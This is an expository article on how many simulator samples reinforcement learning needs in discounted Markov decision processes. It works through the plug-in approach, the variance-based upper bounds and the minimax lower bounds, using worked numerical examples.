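# How many samples reinforcement learning needs from a simulator: discounted and average-reward bounds, and what prior knowledge changes

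## What does it mean to learn from a simulator, and what is being counted?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A learner repeatedly picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation, trying to collect as much reward as it can over the whole run. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs and robots, and more recently to fine-tune large language models. In most of these problems, the learner isn't told how its actions change the situation and has to work that out from data, which can be slow or expensive to collect. Sample complexity is the number of observations a learner needs before it can act almost as well as if it had known the rules from the start.

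The simplest setting has a simulator and finitely many situations and actions. In each call, the learner chooses any situation and action, and the simulator returns one randomly drawn next situation. Since the late 1990s, theorists have been working out how many calls are enough and how many are necessary for any learner.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has S states, A actions in each state, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of then moving to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, make the same assumption and note that one can relax it substantially.

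A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Comparing policies requires a single number for an endless stream of rewards. The discounted criterion supplies one by giving a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π from a starting state s is then the expected weighted total:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

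Since no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This ceiling also serves as the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. At γ = 0.9 it is 10, and a reward loses half its weight in six or seven steps. At γ = 0.99 it is 100, and the halving takes about 69. (Dropping the discount and averaging the reward over an unlimited run gives a different criterion, the gain, for which something else has to play the part of the horizon.)

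Write V*(s) for the best value any policy can reach from s. A single policy reaches it from every state at once, and it can be a simple one: as Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, point out, letting a policy remember the whole history brings no improvement. The optimal action-value function Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

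Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), where V*(s′) is the largest Q*(s′, a′) over actions a′

and the sum runs over all next states s′. An optimal policy takes, in each state, an action with the largest Q*.

Once the probabilities are known, the equation is easy to solve by planning, which uses no data. Value iteration starts from any guess for Q* and repeatedly updates it by putting it into the right-hand side. Each update brings any two guesses closer together, because averaging and taking maxima cannot widen their largest gap and multiplying by γ shrinks it. Every starting guess therefore converges to the one solution, Q*. Getting within ε of it takes about log(initial error/ε)/(1−γ) rounds.

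Learning begins when the probabilities are missing. The learner draws samples, returns a policy π̂, and succeeds if π̂ is ε-optimal:

V^π̂(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε for every state s.

Any ε up to 1/(1−γ) is a meaningful target, but every policy satisfies any larger ε. Because samples are random and may mislead even a good method, the learner is only required to succeed with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

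### A machine that breaks down

Consider a machine with two states, working and broken. It earns 1 per step while working and breaks with probability 0.1. When broken it earns nothing, and repair succeeds with probability 0.5 per step. At γ = 0.9 the values satisfy

V(working) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(working) + 0.1 V(broken)]

V(broken) = 0 + 0.9 × [0.5 V(working) + 0.5 V(broken)].

The second line gives V(broken) = (0.45/0.55) V(working), or about 0.818 V(working). Substituting this into the first line gives 0.1164 V(working) = 1. So a working machine is worth about 8.59 and a broken one about 7.03. The maximum is 10, for a machine that never stops.

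Suppose the owner can now choose, in any working step, to have the machine serviced, which cuts that step's earnings to 0.9 and the chance of a breakdown to 0.05. Servicing once and then running as before is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 8.59 + 0.05 × 7.03), or about 8.56, slightly less than the 8.59 from running without servicing. The optimal policy therefore never services the machine, and Q* in the working state is 8.59 for running and 8.56 for servicing. A learner that doesn't know the probabilities has to work out which action is better when their values differ by only 0.03.

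### Calls to the simulator

In *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms* (1998), Kearns and Singh proposed a way to study such learners. Earlier convergence results assumed that the data came from an exploration policy that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Kearns and Singh objected that this mixes up how good the exploration is with how well an algorithm uses its data. They replaced the exploration policy with an ideal one, a "parallel sampling" routine that returns a random next state for every state-action pair at once. They counted each call to it as SA transitions.

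Later work mostly uses a version that answers one query at a time. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) defines a generative model as a randomized algorithm that takes a state-action pair and outputs its reward and a next state drawn from P(· | s, a). The paper places this model between a full table of probabilities and a single irreversible run through the process.

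With a generative model, the learner doesn't have to explore, as it would in an irreversible run. If the machine broke only once in 10,000 steps, an observer would wait about 100,000 steps to see ten breakdowns and learn much about repairs. With a generative model, ten draws from the broken state take ten calls. For a learner that must follow a fixed exploration policy, Kearns and Singh sketch how to convert their bounds by multiplying them by a factor. This factor grows with the policy's mixing time (how long it takes to forget where it started) and shrinks as the policy visits its least-visited state-action pair more often. If the policy never tries some pair, the factor is infinite.

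This is a strong form of access. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it a "global simulator", in contrast to a local simulator, which can reset only to states the learner has already seen (*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Local access is more realistic. According to *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023), most simulators can provide it by saving checkpoints, while free choice of the state appears mainly in theoretical work. A state that the learner makes up, such as an arbitrary arrangement of a robot's joints, may be impossible, whereas a saved state is known to be possible.

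Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, call the use of a generative model oblivious, or non-adaptive, if the number of draws from each state-action pair is fixed in advance. Under adaptive sampling, each query may depend on the results of all earlier ones. An adaptive owner who has seen enough to rule out servicing can stop sampling the serviced machine and spend the rest of the budget elsewhere, while an oblivious owner must follow the original plan. Adaptive learners can do everything oblivious ones can, so an algorithm that works with oblivious sampling requires less, and an impossibility result for adaptive learners is stronger because it also covers oblivious ones.

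### The empirical MDP

The plainest oblivious method draws n next states from every pair and writes down the frequencies:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = (number of the n draws from (s, a) that landed in s′) / n.

These frequencies, together with the known rewards, define the empirical MDP. The plug-in approach solves the empirical MDP by value iteration or any other planning method, then uses the resulting policy in the true MDP. Kearns and Singh called this the indirect algorithm. It uses SAn samples in total, so analyzing it means determining how large n must be.

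Ten draws from each state of the unserviced machine give some idea of how the estimates behave:

| Breakdowns in 10 draws | Repairs in 10 draws | Estimated value, working | Estimated value, broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8.59 | 7.03 |
| 0 | 5 | 10.00 | 8.18 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.53 | 6.16 |
| 1 | 3 | 8.04 | 5.87 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.19 | 5.63 |

The frequencies match the true probabilities exactly, as in the top row, only about one time in ten. In 35% of cases the ten working draws contain no breakdown, so the empirical machine runs forever. An error of 0.1 in one probability changes the value by more than 1, because the error is repeated at every later step. The typical error in the value from the breakdown frequency alone is about 1.1 with ten draws and 0.11 with a thousand. Reducing the error by a factor of ten requires a hundred times as many samples, which is why all the later bounds contain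 1/ε².

A learner can find a good policy even when its value estimates are wrong. Suppose the service option is available again and gets its own ten draws, making thirty calls in total. The draws show one breakdown for the unserviced machine, none for the serviced one and five repairs. The chance of seeing no breakdown in ten serviced steps is about 60%. In the empirical MDP, a serviced machine earns 0.9 per step forever and is worth 9.0, so the plug-in approach recommends servicing at every step. That policy is actually worth 8.32 from the working state and 6.81 from the broken one. The estimate for the working state was 0.68 too high, but the owner loses only 0.27 by using this policy instead of the optimal one. The learner has therefore succeeded if ε = 0.5 but not if ε = 0.1.

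In large problems, even a very poor model can produce a decent policy. With a million states and a hundred draws per pair, each row of the empirical table has at most a hundred non-zero entries out of a million. Kearns and Singh called such a table, which their own algorithm builds, "a terrible approximation" to the true probabilities, but they proved it good enough for a near-optimal policy. This is possible because the probabilities enter the Bellman equation only through the average Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), which a hundred draws can estimate quite well even though they leave nearly all the individual probabilities at zero.

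### What the bounds count

The count includes only simulator calls, not computing time or memory, although some researchers care about those too. The definition of a sample varies by setting. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* counts a single transition as a sample under a generative model but a whole episode under online access, so one online sample takes as many simulator calls as the episode has steps.

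The count also depends on what the learner must output. The algorithm of Kearns and colleagues returns a good action for one given state by building a tree of sampled futures from that state. The number of simulator calls it makes does not depend on S, but it grows exponentially with the horizon. A learner that must return a good action for every state cannot avoid a dependence on S, but the number of calls it needs can grow far more slowly with the horizon.

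Sample complexity bounds are usually minimax, meaning they concern the best algorithm on the worst problem. An upper bound shows that a particular algorithm succeeds with some number of samples on every MDP with S states, A actions and the given γ. A lower bound shows that with fewer samples every algorithm fails on at least one such MDP, which may differ between algorithms. When the two bounds match, the algorithm is minimax-optimal. A particular MDP can need far fewer samples than these bounds. For example, if every transition is deterministic, one draw per state-action pair reproduces the true MDP exactly, so n = 1 is enough.

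Bounds often agree only "up to logarithmic factors", which authors signal by writing Õ in place of O. One such factor, log(SA/δ), arises because all SA estimates must be good at the same time. The learner therefore allows each estimate a failure probability of only δ/(SA), and the number of draws needed for a failure probability x grows like log(1/x). With 1,000 states, 10 actions and δ = 0.01, the factor is about 14, and ten times as many states would add only 2.3. But some published bounds contain the cube of such a logarithm, and 14 cubed is more than 2,700, so two algorithms can both be optimal up to logarithmic factors and still have guarantees that differ a hundredfold.

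Kearns and Singh's 1998 analysis already had much of this form. They showed that the indirect algorithm needs on the order of (1/ε²)(log(S/δ) + log log(1/ε)) draws per state-action pair. Their formula omits γ, which they treated as a constant, so it doesn't show how the number of draws grows with the horizon.

### Why study so idealised a setting

The simulator model is mainly useful for separating the samples needed for estimation from those needed for exploration. If a problem requires many samples even with a simulator, it will still require many however well the learner explores. Simulators exist for driving, robotics and games, but few theorists would defend the model on those grounds alone. Chen and colleagues treat it as the first of three settings, followed by online learning, where the learner must act to collect data, and offline learning, where it gets a fixed set of old records.

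A learner with a simulator can imitate one that acts in the world by querying the current state, then querying the state that comes back, and so on. Anything a learner can achieve by acting for m steps can therefore be achieved with m simulator calls, so a lower bound on calls is also a lower bound on steps. This argument requires a lower bound that covers adaptive sampling, because following a trajectory means choosing each query based on the last answer. Zurek and Chen's lower bound covers only oblivious sampling, so it does not carry over in this way, but some older and slightly weaker bounds do.

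The main technical difficulty in the plug-in approach is that the policy and the frequencies come from the same data, so standard results about averages of independent draws do not apply directly. Theorists solved this by comparing the empirical MDP with copies that each leave out the data for a single state, a technique from high-dimensional statistics called leave-one-out analysis. Chen and colleagues list several later papers that adapted it to prove that model-based methods are optimal in other reinforcement learning settings.

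## Why does discounted learning cost about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples?

Later work on the plug-in approach put the discount factor back into Kearns and Singh's count. Up to constants and logarithms, the approach needs

n ≈ 1/((1−γ)³ε²) draws per state-action pair, or SA/((1−γ)³ε²) in total.

Doubling the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), multiplies the number of samples by eight. Part of this cubic growth arises because ε is an absolute error. Values can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so a fixed ε becomes a stricter target as the horizon grows. If we instead set ε to a fixed fraction x of the largest possible value, then ε = x/(1−γ) and the formula becomes SA/((1−γ)x²), which grows only linearly with the horizon.

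A problem with 100 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99 has 1,000 state-action pairs and an effective horizon of 100. Its values lie between 0 and 100, so ε = 1 means the learner may lose at most one percent of the largest possible value. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a simple argument gives a bound of about 10⁸ draws per pair, and a better one gives about 10⁶. The two bounds come from different proofs about the same algorithm and data.

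### From wrong probabilities to wrong values

Fix a policy before drawing any data, and ask how well the empirical MDP evaluates it. Let P(s′ | s) be the true transition probabilities under this policy, P̂(s′ | s) the observed frequencies, and V and V̂ the values they lead to. Write PV(s) for the average Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′). The two value functions satisfy

V = r + γPV and V̂ = r + γP̂V̂.

Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

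V̂ − V = γ(P̂ − P)V + γP̂(V̂ − V).

The value error in a state therefore has two parts. One is the one-step error e(s) = (P̂ − P)V(s), which is the mistake in the average value of the next state. The other is the value error the process carries over from that next state. This has the form of a Bellman equation with γe(s) as the reward, so its solution is a discounted sum:

V̂(s) − V(s) = γ Ê[ e(s₀) + γ e(s₁) + γ² e(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

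Here Ê averages over runs of the empirical MDP. Theorists call this identity, or an inequality that follows from it, the simulation lemma.

We can check the lemma on the machine that breaks down. Suppose it breaks down in two of ten draws, so the estimated breakdown probability is 0.2 instead of the true 0.1. The one-step error is 0.1 × (7.03 − 8.59) = −0.156 in the working state and zero in the broken state. Under the estimated probability, the machine works for a discounted total of 7.53 steps. The lemma then gives an error of 0.9 × 7.53 × (−0.156) = −1.06, which matches the difference between the estimated value of 7.53 and the true value of 8.59.

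The weights in the sum add up to γ/(1−γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. A value error is then at most 99 times the largest one-step error, so guaranteeing a value error of at most 1 requires one-step errors of about 0.01 or less.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the fourth power

Each draw from a state returns some next state s′, and hence a number V(s′) between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The one-step error is the gap between the average of n such numbers and their true mean. Hoeffding's inequality bounds this gap using only the range of the numbers. If they lie between 0 and B, the average is within

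B √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the mean with probability at least 1−δ. Set B = 1/(1−γ), allow each of the SA pairs a failure probability of δ/(SA), and multiply by another 1/(1−γ) for the accumulation over the horizon. The value error is then at most

(1/(1−γ)²) √( log(2SA/δ) / (2n) ),

and this is below ε once

n ≥ log(2SA/δ) / (2(1−γ)⁴ε²).

The range of values and the accumulation of error each contribute a factor of the horizon. The number of samples grows with the square of their product, so this bound scales with the fourth power of the horizon. In the example, that is 10⁸ draws per state-action pair and 10¹¹ in total. Including the constant and the logarithm raises the count to about 6 × 10⁸ per pair at δ = 0.01.

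The same bound holds for the optimal action values Q*, although the optimal policy of the empirical MDP depends on the data. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, prove this briefly by comparing the Bellman equations for Q* and for its empirical counterpart Q̂*. As in value iteration, taking maxima cannot widen the gap, so the largest error in Q̂* is at most γ/(1−γ) times the largest one-step error in V*. V* itself does not depend on the samples.

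### Why the cost grows with S and not S²

The transition table in the example has 1,000 rows of 100 probabilities, or S²A = 100,000 entries. A learner could try to estimate every row accurately and compute the values from those estimates. The one-step error is at most the largest value, 100, times the sum of the absolute errors in a row. Keeping this bound below 0.01 requires a sum of about 0.0001. With S possible next states, the sum after n draws can be around √(S/n), so this approach takes S/((1−γ)⁴ε²) draws per state-action pair. That is 10¹⁰ in the example, a hundred times the number required using Hoeffding's inequality.

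The difference arises because most errors in a row of the transition matrix cancel. Some frequencies are too high and others too low, and the Bellman equation uses only their weighted sum. Hoeffding's inequality applies to that sum regardless of the number of next states, so S enters the sample count per state-action pair only through the logarithm.

With 100 states, the saving is easy to miss because 10⁶ draws per state-action pair are enough to estimate each transition probability to within about 0.0005. It matters in problems like the earlier one with a million states, where the draws leave nearly all of the estimated table at zero. Chen and colleagues quantify the saving for a fixed policy. When the horizon and ε stay constant, estimating the policy's values takes on the order of S samples, while its transition matrix has about S² unknown entries.

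The cancellation depends on V being fixed before the draws. If V were chosen after the draws, it could be 100 at every next state that came up too often and 0 at all the others. The errors would then add up instead of canceling, and the extra factor of S would return. V* meets the condition because the draws can't change it. The learner doesn't need to know V*, since only the proof uses it.

### The variance of the whole return

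Hoeffding's inequality treats every state as if its next step could decide between a value of 0 and a value of 100. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance σ² of the numbers. The average of n draws is within

√( 2σ² log(2/δ) / n ) + 2B log(2/δ) / (3n)

of the mean, again with probability at least 1−δ. The second term shrinks in proportion to 1/n and soon becomes small. In the example, after 10⁶ draws per pair, it adds less than 0.1 to the value error.

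This alone doesn't improve the dependence on the horizon. The variance of the next state's value can be as large as a quarter of 1/(1−γ)², and a proof that allows for this at every step gives the fourth power again. The dependence improves because the variance can't be that large at every step of the same run.

Keep the policy fixed. Let v(s) be the variance of V(s′) for a next state s′ drawn from P(· | s), and let W(s) be the variance of the entire discounted return from s. That return equals r(s) plus γ times the return from s′. Its variance therefore splits into the spread between the average returns of different next states and the average spread that remains once s′ is known:

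W(s) = γ² v(s) + γ² Σ P(s′ | s) W(s′).

There is no cross term, because whatever uncertainty remains after s′ is known averages to zero. This is another Bellman equation, with γ²v as the reward and γ² as the discount factor. Unrolling it gives

W(s) = γ² E[ v(s₀) + γ² v(s₁) + γ⁴ v(s₂) + … ].

The first reward is certain and all later rewards together lie between 0 and γ/(1−γ), so W(s) is at most γ²/(1−γ)². Hence

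E[ v(s₀) + γ² v(s₁) + γ⁴ v(s₂) + … ] ≤ 1/(1−γ)².

In the example the right-hand side is 10,000, and this limits the sum over all steps.

The simulation lemma adds up one-step errors, and by Bernstein's inequality these are proportional to standard deviations. The proof therefore needs a bound on the sum of √v(s_t) with weights γᵗ. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ). An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality), which gives

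E[ Σ γᵗ √v(s_t) ] ≤ √( 1/(1−γ) ) × √( E[ Σ γᵗ v(s_t) ] ).

The last sum has weights γᵗ where the variance bound has γ²ᵗ. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this change at most doubles its largest value over starting states. Putting the pieces together,

E[ Σ γᵗ √v(s_t) ] ≤ √( 2/(1−γ)³ ).

For γ = 0.99, this bound is about 1,400. A proof that allowed a standard deviation of 100 at each of 100 steps would give 10,000 instead. Dividing the bound by √n, setting the result equal to ε and solving for n gives 1/((1−γ)³ε²) draws per state-action pair, up to a constant factor, or about 10⁶ in the example.

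A few small problems, all with γ = 0.99, show why large one-step variances don't repeat:

- A single coin toss decides whether the process earns 1 per step forever or nothing. The next state is worth 100 or 0, so the standard deviation is 50, but nothing is uncertain afterwards. The discounted sum of standard deviations is 50.
- A new toss at every step decides whether the next step earns 1 or 0. The two next states differ in value by only 1, because the process tosses again from either of them. The standard deviation is 0.5 at every step and the sum is again 50.
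- A process earns 1 per step and has a 1% chance at each step of stopping for good. Running is worth about 50, the standard deviation is 5, and the process runs for a discounted total of about 50 steps. The sum is about 250.

The last problem is much harder than the other two because its uncertainty is fairly large and lasts a long time. Even so, about 62,000 draws from the running state reduce the typical error in its value to 1.

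The simulation lemma uses runs of the empirical MDP, but the variance bound applies to runs of the true one. With enough data, the two nearly agree. For smaller samples, Chen and colleagues treat the mismatch as what it is, an error in evaluating the same policy with √v as the reward. They apply the same argument to that error, then to the smaller mismatch it leaves, and so on. The number of rounds (six in the example) grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, and each round adds at most half as much as the one before.

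### What Azar, Munos and Kappen proved

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, credit the idea of the variance equation to Sobel's work on the variance of discounted decision processes (1982) and to Munos and Moore (1999). Before the 2012 paper, the best upper bound for the plug-in approach grew with the fourth power of the horizon, and the best lower bound grew with the second. Azar, Munos and Kappen proved matching upper and lower bounds that grow with the third power.

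Their upper bound concerns the estimation of Q*, which requires some care because of the maximum over actions. Azar and colleagues bound the error Q* − Q̂* from above by following the true optimal policy through the empirical MDP, and from below by following the empirical optimal policy through it. Both bounds contain the one-step errors of V* and of no other value function. Bernstein's inequality therefore only has to hold for one fixed function at SA pairs. The theorem states that for ε below 1 a total of

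68 × SA/((1−γ)³ε²) × log(12SA/δ)

samples is enough. The learner then runs value iteration on the empirical MDP for log(6/((1−γ)ε))/log(1/γ) rounds. In the example, with ε just under 1, that is about 640 rounds.

Because of its large constant, the theorem requires about 9.5 × 10⁸ draws per pair at this horizon with δ = 0.01, more than the 6 × 10⁸ from Hoeffding's inequality. With these constants, the variance argument gives the smaller bound only once the horizon exceeds about 150 steps. The comparison of 10⁶ with 10⁸ describes how the two bounds grow, not how many samples either proof shows to be sufficient here.

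### A good estimate of Q* is not yet a good policy

Suppose a learner has an estimate within η of Q* for every state and action, and follows the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. The estimate may be η too high for a bad action and η too low for the best one, so the chosen action can be worse than the best by up to 2η. The policy may repeat this mistake at every step, for a total loss of up to 2η/(1−γ). Agarwal and colleagues credit the 1/(1−γ) factor to Singh and Yee (1994).

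The loss can be that large. Suppose there is only one state, where one action earns 1 per step and the other earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, Q* is 100 for the good action and 99 for the bad one, because taking the bad action once loses only 1 in reward. If we estimate 99.4 for the good action and 99.6 for the bad one, both estimates are off by only 0.6. But the greedy policy then takes the bad action forever and earns nothing, while the optimal policy earns 100.

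So η = 1 guarantees nothing about the policy in the running example, because the bound on the loss is 200 and no policy can lose more than 100. A guaranteed loss of at most 1 requires η = 0.005. Putting an accuracy of order (1−γ)ε into the bound for Q* raises the cost to 1/((1−γ)⁵ε²), which more than cancels the gain from the variance argument:

| What the proof does | Draws per pair | In the example | Total in the example |
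|---|---|---|---|
| Learns every row of the table | S/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ |
| Estimates Q*, Hoeffding | 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 10⁸ | 10¹¹ |
| Estimates Q*, total variance | 1/((1−γ)³ε²) | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| Converts that estimate of Q* into a greedy policy | 1/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ |

The plug-in approach can avoid this loss because its estimates aren't arbitrary numbers near Q*. They are the exact values of policies in one consistent MDP. Let π* be the true optimal policy and π̂ the optimal policy of the empirical MDP, and let V̂ with a policy as superscript be that policy's value in the empirical MDP. Then

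V* − V^π̂ = (V* − V̂^π*) + (V̂^π* − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂).

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the empirical MDP. The loss is therefore at most the sum of two evaluation errors, one for π* and one for π̂, with no further factor of 1/(1−γ). In the earlier example where ten lucky draws made servicing the machine look better than it was, the three brackets for the working state are 0, −0.41 and 0.68, which add up to the actual loss of 0.27.

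The variance argument bounds the error for π*, which is a fixed policy. The error for π̂ is harder to bound, because π̂ depends on the draws and its estimated value tends to be too high. One remedy is to make the bound hold for all policies at once. The example has 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and covering them all raises the logarithmic term from about 12 to about 240. In general this adds a factor of S log A, which brings the total back to S²A.

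*Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2013) uses a more careful version of this approach. According to Agarwal and colleagues, its bound is linear in S and grows with the third power of 1/(1−γ) only when ε is at most 1/√((1−γ)S). For larger ε, the bound grows with the fifth power of 1/(1−γ). This threshold on ε is 1 in the running example and would be 0.1 with 10,000 states.

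Agarwal and colleagues removed this dependence on S with a version of leave-one-out analysis. The one-step error at a state s involves the draws from s and the empirical optimal values V̂*, which depend on those same draws. So they build a copy of the empirical MDP in which s leads only to itself and has a constant reward that makes its value some number u. The copy doesn't use the draws from s. If u equals V̂*(s), every state in the copy has the same optimal value as in the empirical MDP, so the draws from s can influence V̂* only through V̂*(s). The proof applies Bernstein's inequality for each u on a fine grid, and some grid point is always close enough to V̂*(s). A grid of 10,000 points, which is 1/(1−γ)² in the example, adds only about 9 to the logarithm.

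This gives an ε-optimal policy from about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples. The bound was first proved for a limited range of ε and later for every meaningful value. Algorithms that store no model had reached the same rate two years earlier, for ε up to 1.

The factor of 1/(1−γ) remains only in the effect of planning error. If the planner returns a policy that is only ε′-optimal in the empirical MDP, the guarantee of Agarwal and colleagues weakens by 9ε′/(1−γ). In the example, the planner would have to reduce ε′ to about 0.001 to keep this term below 1. That requires more computation but no more samples, and each hundredfold reduction in the error of value iteration takes about 460 more rounds.

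## Could a cleverer algorithm use fewer samples?

In the worst case, no algorithm can beat the plug-in approach's rate of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples by more than a logarithmic factor, although on many problems some methods need fewer samples. The plug-in approach is oblivious, meaning that it draws equally from every state-action pair and doesn't adjust its sampling to what it finds. An oblivious algorithm can beat the worst-case rate only by a constant factor. Zurek and Chen prove this second bound with a family of MDPs that look almost the same. Each contains one action that is slightly better than all the others, and a learner has to test every action to find it.

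### A planted action

Every MDP in the family has S−1 rewarding states and one trap. All actions in a rewarding state earn 1. The process then either stays where it is or falls into the trap, which earns nothing and has no exit. The actions differ only in their probability of staying:

- An ordinary action stays with probability γ.
- The first action in each rewarding state, the baseline, stays with probability γ + (1−γ)²ε/2.
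- One planted action, in one of the rewarding states, stays with probability γ + (1−γ)²ε.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, these probabilities are 0.99, 0.99005 and 0.9901. Repeating an action that stays with probability q has value 1/(1−γq), or 50.25, 50.38 and 50.50 respectively. A learner that chooses the baseline instead of the planted action therefore loses about 0.13. In the running example with 100 states and 10 actions, the planted action can be in any of 99 × 9 = 891 places.

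In a million draws, an ordinary action leads to the trap about 10,000 times and the planted action about 9,900 times. Counts of this size typically vary by about 100 from one batch of draws to the next, so a million draws make the difference only just visible. The same calculation works for any γ and ε. The variance of a single draw is about 1−γ and the two probabilities differ by (1−γ)²ε, so the number of draws needed is about

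(1−γ) / ((1−γ)²ε)² = 1/((1−γ)³ε²).

The third power of the horizon comes from the loop, which repeats the same gamble at every step. Estimating the value to within about 1 took 62,000 draws in the earlier process with a 1% chance of stopping at each step, while 2,500 are enough for a single coin toss between a future worth 100 and one worth nothing. Lower bounds built on such one-off gambles grow only with the square of the horizon, so Azar and colleagues added the loop in 2012.

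### From a good policy to the planted pair

The rest of the proof shows that a learner can't get around this test. It has three steps.

The first step is to show that a good policy can be used to find the planted action. Each rewarding state has exactly one best action, which is the planted action in one state and the baseline in all the others. Zurek and Chen show that a policy, even a randomized one, loses at least ε/27 in some state unless it gives the best action a probability of at least 2/3 in every state. So if a policy loses less than ε/27 in every state, the planted action is the only non-baseline action with a probability of at least 2/3. Without the baselines, all actions in the other states would tie, so a good policy could choose any of them, and the policy would not be enough to identify the planted action.

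Next comes a measure of how much the data can reveal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions P and Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x)/Q(x) ),

the average amount by which one observation from P favors P over Q, on a logarithmic scale. It adds up over independent draws. One draw from an ordinary action contributes about 5 × 10⁻⁷ toward telling it from a planted one in the example, and in general a draw contributes at most 4(1−γ)³ε².

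Suppose a learner facing any one of m = (S−1)(A−1) MDPs, numbered 1 to m, names the right one with probability at least 1−δ. When the data come from MDP j, the m−1 wrong answers together have probability at most δ, or at most δ/(m−1) each on average. But when the data come from MDP k, the learner must answer k with probability at least 1−δ. An answer computed from data cannot separate two distributions better than the data themselves do, so the data from k and j must have a divergence of roughly log((m−1)/δ), on average over k. In the example with δ = 0.01, there are 890 wrong answers and the logarithm is about 11.4, compared with 4.6 if there were only one wrong answer.

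The last step adds up these requirements. MDPs j and k differ in only two state-action pairs, the ones where the planted action sits. If the learner takes n_j and n_k draws from those pairs, the divergence is at most 4(1−γ)³ε²(n_j + n_k). Summing over all ordered choices of j and k counts each n_j exactly 2(m−1) times. With the constants that Zurek and Chen obtain, this gives

8(m−1)(1−γ)³ε² Σ n_j ≥ (m(m−1)/3) log( m/(2δ) ),

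and dividing by the factor in front of the sum gives

Σ n_j ≥ m log( m/(2δ) ) / ( 24(1−γ)³ε² ).

Since m is at least SA/4, this becomes their Theorem 4.5. Take S ≥ 2, A ≥ 3, γ ≥ 1/2, ε ≤ 1/(2(1−γ)) and δ ≤ 1/4. Any oblivious algorithm that returns an (ε/27)-optimal policy with probability at least 1−δ on every MDP in the family needs at least

(SA/96) × 1/((1−γ)³ε²) × log( SA/(8δ) )

samples. The algorithm may divide them unevenly among the pairs and may return a randomized policy. The plug-in approach achieves the same order, so the minimax rate for oblivious sampling is settled up to a constant factor.

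That constant is large. For a loss of at most 1 in the running example, we have to set ε = 27, and at δ = 0.01 the bound is then about 135,000 samples, or 135 per pair. The family itself requires more samples than that. A planted action whose absence causes a loss of about 1 stays with probability 0.9908, and it takes about 15,000 draws to tell it from an ordinary action. The theorem shows how the number of samples grows with S, A, the horizon and ε, but it is a poor guide to the actual number.

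### Which lower bounds cover adaptive learners?

Theorem 4.5 doesn't apply to adaptive learners, because its proof assumes that n_j, the number of draws from pair j, is the same fixed number in every MDP. Under adaptive sampling, that number depends on which MDP produces the data. A learner could draw many samples from pair j when its action looks good and few otherwise, and then the counts in the different MDPs no longer add up to a single budget.

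Some older bounds do cover adaptive learners. Zurek and Chen list one by Even-Dar and colleagues from 2006 that grows with the square of the horizon. Feng, Yin and Yang (2019) proved one that grows with the cube of the horizon in their study of learners that start with a rough model, *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?*

| Lower bound | Order of the total | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
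| Even-Dar and colleagues, 2006 | SA log(1/δ)/((1−γ)²ε²) | Adaptive |
| Azar and colleagues, 2012 and 2013 | SA log(SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) | Adaptive, but the proof has gaps |
| Feng and colleagues | SA log(1/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) | Adaptive |
| Chen and colleagues | SA log(SA)/((1−γ)³ε²) at failure probability 1/4 | Equal, fixed numbers of draws |
| Zurek and Chen | SA log(SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) | Oblivious |

Azar and colleagues' bound would settle the adaptive case for estimating Q* if its proof were complete. Zurek and Chen identify two gaps in the 2013 version of the proof, and the 2012 conference paper contains the same steps.

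The first gap is that a learner may be able to infer one pair's value from draws belonging to other pairs. Azar and colleagues consider only estimators that compute Q*(s, a) from draws belonging to (s, a), reasoning that draws from different pairs are independent. But in each of the two MDPs their argument uses, all the looping states share the same probability of staying, so draws from one pair also help estimate the values of all the others. A learner that pooled its data could tell the two MDPs apart with about 1/((1−γ)³ε²) draws in total, without the factor SA. In the running example, that would be a million draws instead of a billion.

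The second gap arises only under adaptive sampling. Azar and colleagues treat the errors at different state-action pairs as independent once the number of draws from each pair is known. But if the learner uses the results at one pair to decide how many times to sample another, the draw counts depend on those results, and conditioning on the counts can make the errors dependent.

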